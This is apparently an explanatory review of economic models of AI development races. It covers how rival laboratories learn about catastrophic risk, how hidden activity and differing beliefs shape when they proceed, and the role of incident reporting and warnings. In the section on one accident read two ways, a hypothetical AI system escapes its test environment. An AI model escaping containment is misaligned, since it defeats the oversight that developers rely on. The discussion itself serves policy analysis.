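Suppose both players start with a belief of 50%. If A begins today, B does best to wait 1.8 years, by which time the absence of a catastrophe will have lowered B's belief to 45%. But if B is going to begin in 1.8 years, A would rather wait and begin 1.8 years after B. Each player prefers to go second if the other will start within about seven years. If the rival will start later than that, the wait is too long to be worthwhile, and the player begins at once. No pair of dates suits both players, so there is no equilibrium in which either of them picks a definite date.

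When activity is visible, players avoid this problem by putting only part of their effort into the risky action. That doesn't work when activity is hidden. A player that was indifferent between the two actions could secretly put full effort into the risky one for a month. If nothing went wrong, it would be a little more optimistic than its plan had assumed, and would strictly prefer to continue. Bonatti and Hörner show that a player's best plan is therefore always to avoid the risky action completely until some date and then take it full-time until a breakdown.

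Each player therefore chooses its start date at random, so that its rival cannot predict it. In the running example, each player starts at once with probability 25%, waits 5.8 years (the longest anyone waits) with probability 50%, and otherwise starts at some point in between. With two players this is the only equilibrium, so the theory is more definite here than when activity is visible and players can take turns in many different ways.

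Adding players makes the waiting worse. With ten players who start at 50%, each has only a 3% chance of beginning immediately and an 85% chance of waiting the maximum time, which is now almost 13 years. The chance that at least one player begins immediately falls from 44% to 25%.

### How one starting belief becomes two

After 5.8 years without a breakdown, both players in the two-player example are certain to be active. A player that began at the start now puts the danger at 32%, while one that has only just begun puts it at 45%. Both had the same initial belief, saw the same public record and reasoned correctly. Their estimates differ because the early starter has also seen its own activity cause no harm.

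The gap between their estimates shrinks but never quite disappears. From then on, each player knows that the other is active, though not when it began, and both learn equally fast. After five more quiet years, the early starter puts the probability of danger at 15% and the late starter puts it at 23%. The late starter's odds of danger are still 1.8 times the early starter's.

The players would end this disagreement by sharing their records. If one had been active for the whole 5.8 years and the other had been idle, both would move to 36%. The early starter would become more worried, because it had been counting risky use by its rival that never took place. Sharing records would not be enough if the players disagreed because they started with different beliefs.

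Hidden histories may matter most after an accident that is suggestive but not conclusive. If an accident multiplied the odds of danger by five, players who had put the probability of danger at 15% and 23% would raise it to 46% and 61%, and one might continue while the other stopped. Bonatti and Hörner don't solve this version of the game, but they expect it to produce greater disagreement, with the players who started earliest the most likely to continue. If everyone stopped, they would learn nothing more and their beliefs would remain different.

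As evidence, they cite the uneven spread of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers across American states, along with other research on slow learning between firms. Their model would produce that pattern, but so would differences in soil, income or medical training.

### When it helps to be watched

Hiding activity makes both players worse off. The table adds the hidden-activity game to the values for the running example.

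| Belief in danger | Activity hidden | Activity visible | If they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 55% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The "visible" column is for the symmetric equilibrium. When activity is hidden, a player cannot encourage its rival with a trial, so the encouragement effect disappears and nobody starts above 60%. The players also lose from bad coordination, since each would do better if it knew when the other had begun. Larger groups don't help. At 50%, each player gets 5.0 whether there are two players or ten.

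With good news, visibility has the opposite effect. When rivals see a year of trials without a success, they become more pessimistic and so experiment less. If the trials are hidden, players who affect each other only through information keep experimenting until they reach the lone actor's cutoff. If the trials are visible, total experimentation in the symmetric equilibrium is the same but is spread over an unlimited time. Bonatti and Hörner conclude that whether policy should make activity visible depends on which kind of news a technology produces.

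Being able to see a rival's trials helps in that model because the players take too little risk. When a disaster would hit both players, they tend to take too much risk. Visibility may still help in that case, because a player is less tempted to go first if its rival can see the trial and follow.

Bonatti and Hörner suggest two remedies that don't require players to reveal what they are doing. A mediator such as a trade association could privately advise each player when to start, and they find that even slightly coordinated dates improve on independent ones. Players could also insure each other, so that if one had a breakdown, the rest would cover part of the cost. A well-designed scheme would produce the cooperative outcome whether or not activity was visible, because a player that waited would no longer escape the cost of its rival's accidents. But such insurance would be worth nothing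 after a terminal catastrophe.

### When a rival hides the results instead

A player may see a rival's activity but not its results. For example, a company may announce a product but not disclose a serious accident during its use. Suppose a player knows that its rival has been active for five years but thinks there is an even chance that the rival would have concealed a breakdown. Hearing of no breakdown then lowers the player's belief from 50% to 45%, the same drop as when breakdowns were public but there was an even chance that the rival had been idle. Secrecy about either activity or breakdowns can remove more than half of what the player would have learned.

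Players can also exploit the uncertainty. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players that take turns choosing between a safe lever and a risky one. Each sees the other's choices but not its payoffs. The model uses good news, and a player that has had a success keeps pulling the risky lever.

Suppose each try costs 1, a good lever has a 10% chance of paying 30 per try, players discount by 5% per round, and they initially think the lever has a 50% chance of being good. If results were public, the two players would give up after 17 failures in total, although 22 would be best for them jointly. When results are private, they never give up sooner than with public results. In equilibria without randomisation, they make between 22 and 44 tries in total.

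Players experiment for longer, because a player that keeps trying leads its rival to suspect that it has found something. The rival then experiments more, and the first player learns from the rival's response. The rival knows that it may be being fooled, so it gives the evidence less weight. Renault and colleagues prove that players cannot encourage each other for ever if the lever is bad. As each player becomes surer that the other will continue regardless, it learns less from the other's persistence, and it eventually stops because of its own failures.

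The result about too much experimentation doesn't carry over directly to a race where the news is bad, such as an accident, because a player that privately discovers a danger has a reason to stop, while one that privately discovers a success has a reason to continue. Stopping would be the more revealing choice in such a race. If a company abruptly abandoned a profitable system, its rivals might suspect a hidden accident. A company that carried on might have had no accident or might be hiding one.

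### How hidden progress undermines restraint

Firms may also not know how capable their rivals are, and this matters even when everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model of racing and pacing, so that a firm's new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead before the rival finds out. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the rival takes a year to find out, the lead equals six months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up because both firms now develop at the same speed.

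The next table keeps the profit figures from the earlier example of racing and pacing and adds a discount rate of 15%. The hazard again doesn't depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety. The lags follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
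| 10% or more | Any lag |

In this example, a lag of several months prevents pacing only if the hazard is barely high enough for pacing to work at all. Secrecy would matter more if firms could conceal progress for years. At every lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, so a short lag allows restraint but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal development.

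A firm may also be unable to tell whether its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that develop until they choose to stop for good. There is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm is still advancing. Each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay, so a rival that hasn't been reported as stopped may still be racing or may already have stopped.

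Suppose the hazard is 25% a year and the profit figures and discount rate are the same as above. Both firms would stop immediately if each could see right away when the other stopped. If news that a rival had stopped took more than five years to arrive on average, racing until disaster struck would also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped alone would spend too long losing ground to a rival that was still creating risk.

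However, faster news does not always help, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm has moderate doubts about whether the other is rational enough ever to stop, faster news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium then returns only when news becomes faster still.

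### Would a rival believe a warning?

A company that found evidence of danger could tell its rivals, and it would have good reason to if a catastrophe would hurt everyone. But its rivals know that it would also gain if a false alarm slowed them down, so they may not believe the warning.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers two laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

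The first result is a "hysteresis trap". The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second result is that if a laboratory discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe, its rival may stop trusting the evidence they share.

Suspicion can weaken a warning so much that a rival carries on despite it. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. If the rival trusts a report of an alarm, the report multiplies its odds of danger by four, which raises its estimated probability of danger from 30% to 63%. In the running example, that would be enough to stop a lone actor. Now suppose the rival thinks that a laboratory whose test found nothing would claim an alarm half the time. It would then expect to hear a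 warning about 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, so the same report would raise its estimate only to 39%, and it would carry on.

In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself, so warnings are more credible between rivals with similar systems and skills. A leader would find it harder to convince rivals of a danger that only its most advanced system could show, although that may be when a warning matters most.

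Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers, evaluators and governments may also suppress information if disclosing a risk before it is fixed could expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation. They favoured sharing general findings widely but giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, partly because full publication could help people misuse the systems.

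### What would reporting channels reveal?

A channel for reporting incidents reveals outcomes. It would help most with lesser accidents, which a company could conceal, since people would know about a large catastrophe without a report. But a report that nothing has happened is hard to interpret without knowing how much risk anyone took, because an incident register would be just as empty after one player-year without an incident as after six.

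Bonatti and Hörner cite as an example the US Food and Drug Administration's identification system for medical devices, which provides information on both how widely each device is used and its results. Doctors can then compare the number of failures with the number of patients.

AI has no system this complete. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If they use it only for that purpose, each government would learn about outcomes, but not how far the other's laboratories had gone without an accident. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. These reports also mainly cover outcomes, and competitors learn nothing from them unless the regulator passes on the lesson. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) counts Article 55 and the transparency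 reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as only partial versions of the sector-wide system it proposes. That system would also collect early signs that a model was escaping control and send them to an independent group.

The US think tank IFP has urged Congress to legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also wants companies to publish information about how far they have automated their own AI research. This would reveal something about the companies' actions, which incident reports leave out.

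The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). An auditor inside a company might see its activity as well as its accidents, but rivals would learn about either only if the auditor could tell them.

Gan also considers a far more radical form of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes its capability findings. No laboratory could then get ahead of the others, so in his model they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In his illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on how much they devote to research would lengthen that period to 69 months.

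That result depends on laboratories sharing what they find. If they reveal only how capable they are, the race could either ease or intensify. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models rivals who can sacrifice safety for performance, and finds that they compete less when they learn they are far apart but have more reason to sacrifice safety when they learn they are nearly level. An evaluator who reported capabilities might therefore calm a race with a clear leader and intensify a close one.

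## Do players with different starting beliefs come to agree while nothing goes wrong?

In most of the games so far, including Keller and Rady's, rivals start with the same belief about the danger. When rivals with hidden records came to disagree, they could resolve the disagreement by sharing those records. But two laboratories might disagree from the start and have no hidden records to share. Suppose one puts the probability of danger at 50% and the other at 95%. Both see everything that either does, and they agree on the constant hazard λ of a dangerous technology. Will their beliefs converge as the record without a breakdown grows?

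### Constant odds, changing gaps

If nothing goes wrong for T years, both players multiply their odds of danger by the same factor, e^(−λT), so the ratio of their odds doesn't change. The optimist starts with odds of 1 and the pessimist with odds of 19, so the pessimist's odds stay 19 times the optimist's throughout.

The gap in percentage points behaves differently. The table uses λ = 0.1 and adds a third player that starts at 5%.

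| Quiet player-years | Started at 5% | Started at 50% | Started at 95% | Gap between the 50% and 95% players | Gap between the 5% and 50% players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 95% | 45 points | 45 points |
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 92% | 54 | 35 |
| 15 | 1.2% | 18% | 81% | 63 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 12% | 72% | 60 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 5% | 49% | 44 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 11% | 11 | 0.6 |

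Both pairs begin 45 points apart, with odds that differ by a factor of 19, but the more worried pair moves apart for about 15 player-years while the other steadily converges. Quiet years lower a belief fastest at 50% and very slowly near 95%, so the optimist's belief in the more worried pair at first falls much faster than the pessimist's. The gap widens while the two beliefs add up to more than 100% and narrows once they add up to less. Two laboratories could therefore drift apart over a clean record even if both were reading the evidence correctly.

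Players can still act differently when their beliefs are close. After 50 quiet player-years, the players who started at 50% and 95% are 11 points apart, but the pessimist still thinks danger is about 17 times as likely as the optimist does. If a player who causes a disaster loses 3,000, a lone actor goes ahead only when its belief in danger is below about 1%, so the optimist would go ahead and the pessimist would not. If both start above a given cutoff, the pessimist reaches it ln(19)/λ player-years after the optimist. That delay is about 29 player-years with a hazard of 0.1 and 294 with a hazard of 0.01.

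### What would settle the argument?

A conclusive breakdown would immediately end the disagreement by moving both players' beliefs to 100%. Until then, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to its own. The optimist puts the chance of a breakdown in the next 20 player-years at 43%, and the pessimist puts it at 82%. On average, the optimist expects the pessimist's belief to fall from 95% to about 84%, while the pessimist expects the optimist's to rise from 50% to about 84%. If a harmless test could supply the same information, both might support it in the hope of persuading the other.

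A quiet record also supports the optimist's forecast over the pessimist's. The optimist gave 20 quiet player-years a 57% chance and the pessimist gave them 18%, so the optimist's probability was 3.2 times as high. For 50 quiet player-years the ratio is 8.9. It can never pass 10, because the optimist gave an endless quiet record a 50% chance and the pessimist gave it 5%.

That limit is the key to a general theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the result and its proof. Two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data. If the second person rules out everything that the first rules out, the second can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. For both to be certain of merging,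 each must rule out exactly what the other does. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreement on what events are possible.

The proof tracks the same ratio of forecasts, which converges to a finite, positive value under the theorem's condition. Once the ratio can hardly change any more, the two observers must assign close probabilities to every future event, because an event to which they assigned very different probabilities would change the ratio.

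As long as someone keeps taking the risk until a breakdown, the players' forecasts in the running example differ most on whether a breakdown will ever happen. The size of that difference is the gap in percentage points shown in the table. The theorem guarantees that this gap eventually closes, but the gap can widen first, as it does here.

### When does agreement fail or come too late?

A player certain of safety and a player certain of danger stay 100 percentage points apart in their beliefs, however many years pass without a catastrophe. Both think such a year is possible, so it can't prove either of them wrong.

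If one developer is certain of safety and its rival puts the probability at 50%, the certain developer expects the rival to agree eventually. The rival thinks there is an even chance of a breakdown, which the certain developer considers impossible. If a breakdown did occur, Bayes' rule would not determine what that developer should then believe.

Even when the condition holds, players can agree about the near future long before they agree about the distant future. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin who initially put the chance of heads at 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses, they are about one point apart on the next toss, but their probabilities for some event in the coin's long-run future still differ by 23 points. The two laboratories could also seem closer in their beliefs than they are. At the start, they put the chance of a breakdown in the next player-year at about 5% and 9%, even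 though they are 45 points apart on whether the technology is dangerous.

If everyone stops taking the risk, the players agree that there will be no breakdown, but they disagree as much as before about what would happen if someone took it.

Players who start with the same belief can also drift apart if they disagree about how much evidence a quiet year provides. Suppose both start with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, but one thinks a dangerous technology would have a hazard of 0.1 per player-year and the other thinks 0.01. After 20 quiet player-years, their beliefs are 33 percentage points apart. Their forecasts will eventually merge because both allow for a breakdown at any date or never, but merging could take centuries.

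### One accident, two readings

A warning event can separate players much faster. Suppose an AI system escapes its test environment but does no serious harm. One laboratory, which had put the probability of danger at 55%, takes this as proof and moves to 100%. Its rival, at 30%, blames a configuration error that could have happened with any system and keeps its estimate. The gap between them grows from 25 points to 70.

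They could even move in opposite directions. If the rival thought that careful developers were more likely both to notice such errors and to build safe systems, it might halve its odds and move to 18%.

In each case, a player multiplies their odds that the technology is dangerous by the probability of the event if the technology is dangerous, divided by its probability if the technology is safe. The ratio of the two players' odds stays the same only if they agree on that multiplier.

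A player who starts out optimistic can reasonably blame an alarm on a misconfigured test. Suppose one player thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, another thinks there is a 50% chance, and both think there is an 80% chance that the test works. A working test raises an alarm if and only if the system is dangerous, while a misconfigured one raises an alarm half the time regardless. An alarm is then nine times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one.

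| After an alarm | Player that started at 5% | Player that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 32% | 90% |
| Probability that the test was misconfigured | 71% | 20% |

Before the alarm, both players thought there was a 20% chance that the test was misconfigured. Afterwards, the optimist thinks misconfiguration is the most likely explanation and the pessimist doesn't, although both used the same rule and their odds still differ by a factor of 19. They can settle this dispute by inspecting the test. If it was working, both move to 100%, and if it wasn't, they go back to 5% and 50%.

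### Why small doubts can prevent agreement

Inspection may not help if the players never agreed on what the test's results would mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even very slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can keep people from ever agreeing.

This version of their example adds numbers. Laboratory A is 99% sure that dangerous systems raise an alarm in about 80% of tests and safe ones in about 20%, within a percentage point. Laboratory B is equally sure that the figures are about 75% and 25%. Each allows a 1% chance that the alarm rate is unrelated to danger. A initially puts the probability of danger at one-third, and B puts it at two-thirds.

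Suppose that 80% of a very large number of tests raise alarms. A becomes almost certain of danger. B had expected 75% or 25%, so it concludes that the test doesn't measure danger and returns to its starting belief of 67%. If the rate is 75%, B becomes almost certain of danger and A returns to 33%. If neither expected the rate, both return to their starting beliefs. Whatever the rate, their beliefs end up at least about 33 percentage points apart.

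Each laboratory was almost certain in advance that it would learn the truth and that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any standard learning model, some arbitrarily small doubts leave a substantial disagreement of this kind.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. After thousands of tests, A and B both expect about 80% of future tests to raise alarms, so their forecasts of the data have merged, but they still disagree about what an alarm means.

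Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people change how they interpret evidence when there is too much of it. Nuclear residue at three sites might look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. A safety test that flagged every system, including obviously harmless ones, would probably lose credibility in the same way.

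This result has two limitations. The first is that it depends on how fast the probability a player gives to surprising alarm rates falls as the rates get further from what the player expected. Disagreement persists if the probability falls slowly, but not if it falls very fast, as in a normal distribution.

The second is that it concerns the very long run. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that beliefs can come close together for long periods before diverging. In the example, 16 alarms in 20 tests would make both laboratories more than 99% sure of danger, because 20 tests are too few to distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 80%. If the rate stayed at 80%, B's belief in danger would fall to 94% after 1,000 tests and 68% after 2,000. Automated tests can produce that many results, but serious accidents will hopefully be much rarer, so disputes about accidents are more likely to come from openly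 different interpretations of a few events.

### When the optimist goes first

In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz explore how lasting disagreement affects coordination, trading and bargaining. Such disagreement can make players' decisions easier in an experimentation game.

With private harm, a disaster costs the player that causes it 30 and its rival nothing. Suppose one player puts the danger at 30% and the other at 55%, and each knows what the other thinks. The optimist's 30% is below the short-sighted cutoff of 33%, so it expects to make money even in the first year and takes the risk whatever its rival does. With an active rival, the pessimist does best to wait until its own belief falls to 45%. Its odds must fall from 1.22 to 0.83, which takes about 3.8 years without a breakdown. By then the optimist's belief has fallen to 23%.

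The optimist in effect experiments for the pessimist, without being paid to, because it considers the activity worthwhile. Here the difference in beliefs determines who goes first, which theory leaves open when both players start at 55%.

The pessimist values its position at 5.0. With an equally worried rival, it would get 4.2 in the symmetric equilibrium and 4.6 if the two cooperated. It does better with a rival it thinks is too optimistic because that rival does more than its share of the testing. The optimist's position is worth 10.9, which is more than the 10 it would get with no rival but less than the 11.6 it would get if the pessimist joined the testing from the start.

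### How shared harm spoils the bargain

If both players now lose 30 in a disaster, the optimist still goes ahead. The pessimist joins immediately because it no longer gains anything by waiting.

| Outcome | Value to the optimist, by its own belief | Value to the pessimist, by its own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Private harm: the pessimist waits 3.8 years | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| Shared harm: both go ahead at once | 8 | −2 |
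| Neither ever goes ahead | 0 | 0 |

The pessimist benefits from the optimist's confidence when harm is private, but when harm is shared, that confidence leaves the pessimist worse off than if nobody had started.

The difference in beliefs also removes the players' shared interest in an agreement. Two players at 55% would both welcome a binding promise to hold back, but here only the pessimist would. The pessimist would pay up to 2 for such a promise and the optimist would want at least 8, so no payment would satisfy both.

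A larger disaster could make a deal between them possible again. If the loss to each were 60, the optimist would value going ahead at only 0.8, while the pessimist would expect to lose about 15. If the pessimist paid the optimist an amount between those two to stop, each would be better off by its own estimate. But a player that hoped to be paid for stopping would have a reason to exaggerate its optimism. Guerreiro and colleagues found that developers have a reason to understate their optimism when they face a tax that is higher for optimists.

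In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this sort of disagreement may not affect behaviour. With the prize and cost used earlier, players race unless they are at least 90% sure of catastrophe, so a player who is 30% sure and one who is 55% sure would both race.

### The missing model

An AI race probably combines a danger that rivals learn about, a prize for being first, and rivals who start with different beliefs. A search found no model with all three, though several models have two.

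| Model | Do players learn about the danger? | Is there a prize for being first? | Do starting beliefs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Rady | Yes | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, between a developer and society |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No | Yes | Yes, about whose system is safer |

Choi and colleagues describe another related study, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in which firms receive private signals about a risky project and race to be first to invest in it. The firms' beliefs can differ, but the differences come from these signals rather than from different starting beliefs, and the study doesn't deal with safety or harm to society. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that may stop for good, the firms know the hazard but are unsure whether a rival is rational.

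The running example suggests that a combined model might be very sensitive to the advantage of being first. With private harm, the pessimist at 55% gains only about 0.35 by waiting 3.8 years instead of joining at once. If arriving late permanently reduced its later income by more than about 4%, it would start immediately. Even a small prize for being first could therefore make a worried player behave like a confident one, and an observer who saw both racing could not infer that they agreed about the danger.

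## Does safety at today's capability show that the next step is safe?

In the learning models so far, a dangerous technology is equally dangerous every year, so a year without a disaster always makes players more optimistic. But the risk AI developers take changes with each new system, because each is more capable than the last, and some level of capability may be the first at which a disaster happens.

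Suppose a disaster happens when capability first passes an unknown threshold. A developer that reaches level c safely learns only that the threshold is above c. How safe the next step should then seem depends on where the developer already thought the threshold might be.

One player has a bounded prior (a starting belief with an upper limit), under which the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Another has a long-tailed prior, under which the chance of reaching level c safely is 100/(100 + c), so the threshold could be extremely high. Both think the first unit of capability carries a risk of about 1%. The table adds a third player, who thinks every unit carries the same 1% risk.

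| Units passed safely | Next unit's risk, bounded prior | Same risk for every unit | Next unit's risk, long-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

The two players start with the same estimate of the next unit's risk and see the same 50 safe units. The player with the bounded prior now estimates that the next unit's risk is twice as high as at the start, while the player with the long-tailed prior estimates that it is a third lower. Neither has made a mistake. The first player believes the threshold must lie in the 50 units that remain, so each of those units is now twice as likely to contain it. The second player takes the safe record as evidence that thresholds tend to be high.

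### Where do the two priors come from?

The long-tailed prior is equivalent to believing that every unit carries the same unknown risk, with a best guess of 1% and an exponential spread around it. Safe units are then evidence that the risk is small. Safe experience also counts as evidence of safety in the earlier models, because players are unsure whether the technology is dangerous at all. The players' optimism after a year without a catastrophe comes from that assumption as much as from the evidence.

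The bounded prior suits someone who is certain that sufficiently capable AI will be disastrous, at least without better safety methods, and is unsure only how much capability is enough. A player might also be sure that the threshold lies in a narrower range, such as between 60 and 80. It then learns nothing from 50 safe units, because it already expected them to be safe, and it still thinks the risk will jump from zero to 5% a unit at level 60.

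The safety record does little to show which prior is better. The chance of 50 safe units was 50% under the bounded prior and 67% under the long-tailed one. An observer who began undecided between the two would now give the long-tailed prior a probability of only 57%, and would put the next unit's risk at 1.24%, higher than at the start. Passing level 100 safely would settle the question, because disaster by then is certain under the bounded prior but has only an even chance under the long-tailed one.

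Much of the theory assumes the first player's view. Diekert assumes that the risk of a further step never falls as the known safe level rises, and *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) makes the same assumption. This makes the mathematics tractable but excludes the long-tailed prior, so results about when to stop that rely on it are not neutral between the two players.

### When should a lone developer stop?

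Suppose that a system at level c earns c a year for as long as no disaster happens. At the usual 5% discount rate, that income is worth 20c today. A disaster ends the income and costs a further D. If h is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, the unit is worth adding when

20 > h · (20c + D)

The left side is the gain from one more unit of capability, and the right side is the expected loss from trying to get it. h is about 1/(100 − c) under the bounded prior and about 1/(100 + c) under the long-tailed prior.

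| Further loss D from a disaster | Stops at, bounded prior | Stops at, same risk for every unit | Stops at, long-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | Never |
| 1,000 | 25 | 50 | Never |
| 1,600 | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Above 2,000 | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

All three players agree about whether to begin but disagree about where to stop. For the player with the long-tailed prior, the perceived risk of each further unit falls as fast as income grows, so if the first unit is worth the risk, every later one is too. With D at 1,000, this player would accept a 90% chance of disaster to reach level 900. That conclusion relies on income growing without limit. If the benefits levelled off at 300, the player would stop there, after accepting a 75% chance of disaster.

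In this example, under the bounded prior, the developer has a 75% chance of getting from 0 to 25 safely, whether it goes up in one leap or in many small steps. Diekert uses this to show that a resource user should experiment at most once. Since splitting the increase into smaller steps doesn't make it safer, and waiting delays the benefit, the user should take the whole step at the start and then stop. A player that stops learns nothing more about higher levels, so it has no reason to start again later.

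Real developers have several reasons to go more slowly. One is that going further past the threshold may do more damage. Diekert finds that repeated steps make sense only if this extra damage is large enough. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies this tension for a resource whose level also fluctuates at random. The owner runs an immediate risk of tipping the system, and learns about where the tipping point is, only when the level reaches a new low. In some cases the owner would like to extract a large amount at once without overshooting the tipping point. It can't do this because it doesn't know where the tipping point is, so no best policy exists. It can only approximate that plan by extracting gradually but extremely fast.

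In AI, the equivalent of a new low is a new highest capability. A developer that releases ten more products at a level it has already reached learns nothing more about the next level.

### Who goes first onto new ground?

In the constant-hazard models, a player that waits for its rival's results still faces some risk when it joins in. If both players share the same threshold, a follower faces no risk until it reaches the leader's level, which makes waiting much more attractive.

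*A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold* (Chen, 2020) studies players who search for such a threshold and get chances at random times to revise their positions. A player that crosses it suffers a breakdown and leaves the game. The harm falls only on that player, so the others benefit from learning where the danger lies.

The temptation to let a rival go first can be strong. In the running example, suppose both players have the bounded prior, D is 1,000, and a follower can catch up immediately at no cost. If the leader goes to level 25, where a lone developer would stop, its position is worth 125 and the follower's is worth about 438. The follower's is worth more because it gets the same capability and keeps whatever level proved safe even if the leader is ruined.

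Each player would therefore like the other to lead. If both use the same Markov strategy, they advance just fast enough to leave each other indifferent between leading and waiting. Their combined speed starts at 1.25 units a year and then falls, so they take about 15 years to reach level 10 and a century to reach level 20. A lone developer equally free to choose its speed would go to level 25 at once. Each player's position is worth 125, no more than it would be alone, because the delay cancels any gain from sharing the discovery.

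If the two players cooperated, they would send one ahead to test new levels, up to level 50, for an average value of 375 each. Sending one first helps because if both moved to an untested level together, the second would add no information and both could be ruined. In Keller and Rady's constant-hazard model, by contrast, a planner never gains by sending one player first.

This argument requires the two systems to have the same threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that their thresholds are unrelated. A follower that went straight to level 50 after its rival had reached it safely would then face a 10% chance of disaster, instead of none. That is much less than the leader faced, but too much to treat level 50 as known to be safe for the follower.

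### What if the leader's disaster hits everyone?

When a disaster costs both players their incomes and a further 1,000 each, waiting no longer protects the follower. But if the follower can still catch up at once, the two have the same interests. Whoever adds the next unit, each player gains 20 if it is safe, and both lose equally if it goes wrong. Both therefore want to stop at 25, as would a planner acting for the pair.

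The leader takes too much risk when it keeps the gains to itself. If the rival stayed at level 0 and could never catch up, the leader would still go to 25, while the planner wouldn't start at all, because the shared loss would be the same but only one player would benefit. A prize for being first has the same effect. So easy imitation, which discourages exploration when harm is private, removes a reason to take excessive risk when harm is shared.

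Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms stop permanently, can be read as a race towards an unknown threshold because only the leader's advance creates risk. A constant hazard corresponds to a player believing that each unit of advance carries the same risk.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when its rival stops, the leader goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that wrongly assumed its rival's capability was fixed. These two limits coincide if each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits by 2%, however advanced its rival is. Under the bounded prior, the next unit's risk reaches 2% at level 50, and the frontier stops there in every equilibrium. Under the long-tailed prior, the risk would never reach 2%, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it also assumes that the risk never falls.

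If this view is right, slowing a laggard does nothing for safety until it is close to overtaking the leader, so a regulator should focus on the leader. That would be bad advice if every system in use created its own danger.

### Risk from each step and risk from each month

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger. Step risk comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability a developer adds, not how fast. State risk comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it grows the longer the system stays there.

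The threshold model has only step risk, while the earlier bandit models have only state risk because λ is a hazard per year of use. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race with irreversible stopping has step risk. Their model of racing and pacing has state risk, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

The distinction matters for any proposal to slow down. Suppose a laboratory has 50 units of capability to gain, with a step risk of 0.5% per unit and a state risk of 0.5% per month.

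| How the laboratory covers the 50 units | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|
| 5 units a month | 26% |
| 1 unit a month | 39% |
| A 12-month pause, then 5 units a month, with nothing learned | 30% |
| The same pause, in which safety research halves all later risk | 19% |

Going slowly doesn't change the step risk, but it adds 40 months of state risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of capability isn't safe. Extra time helps here only because the laboratory uses it to make later systems safer.

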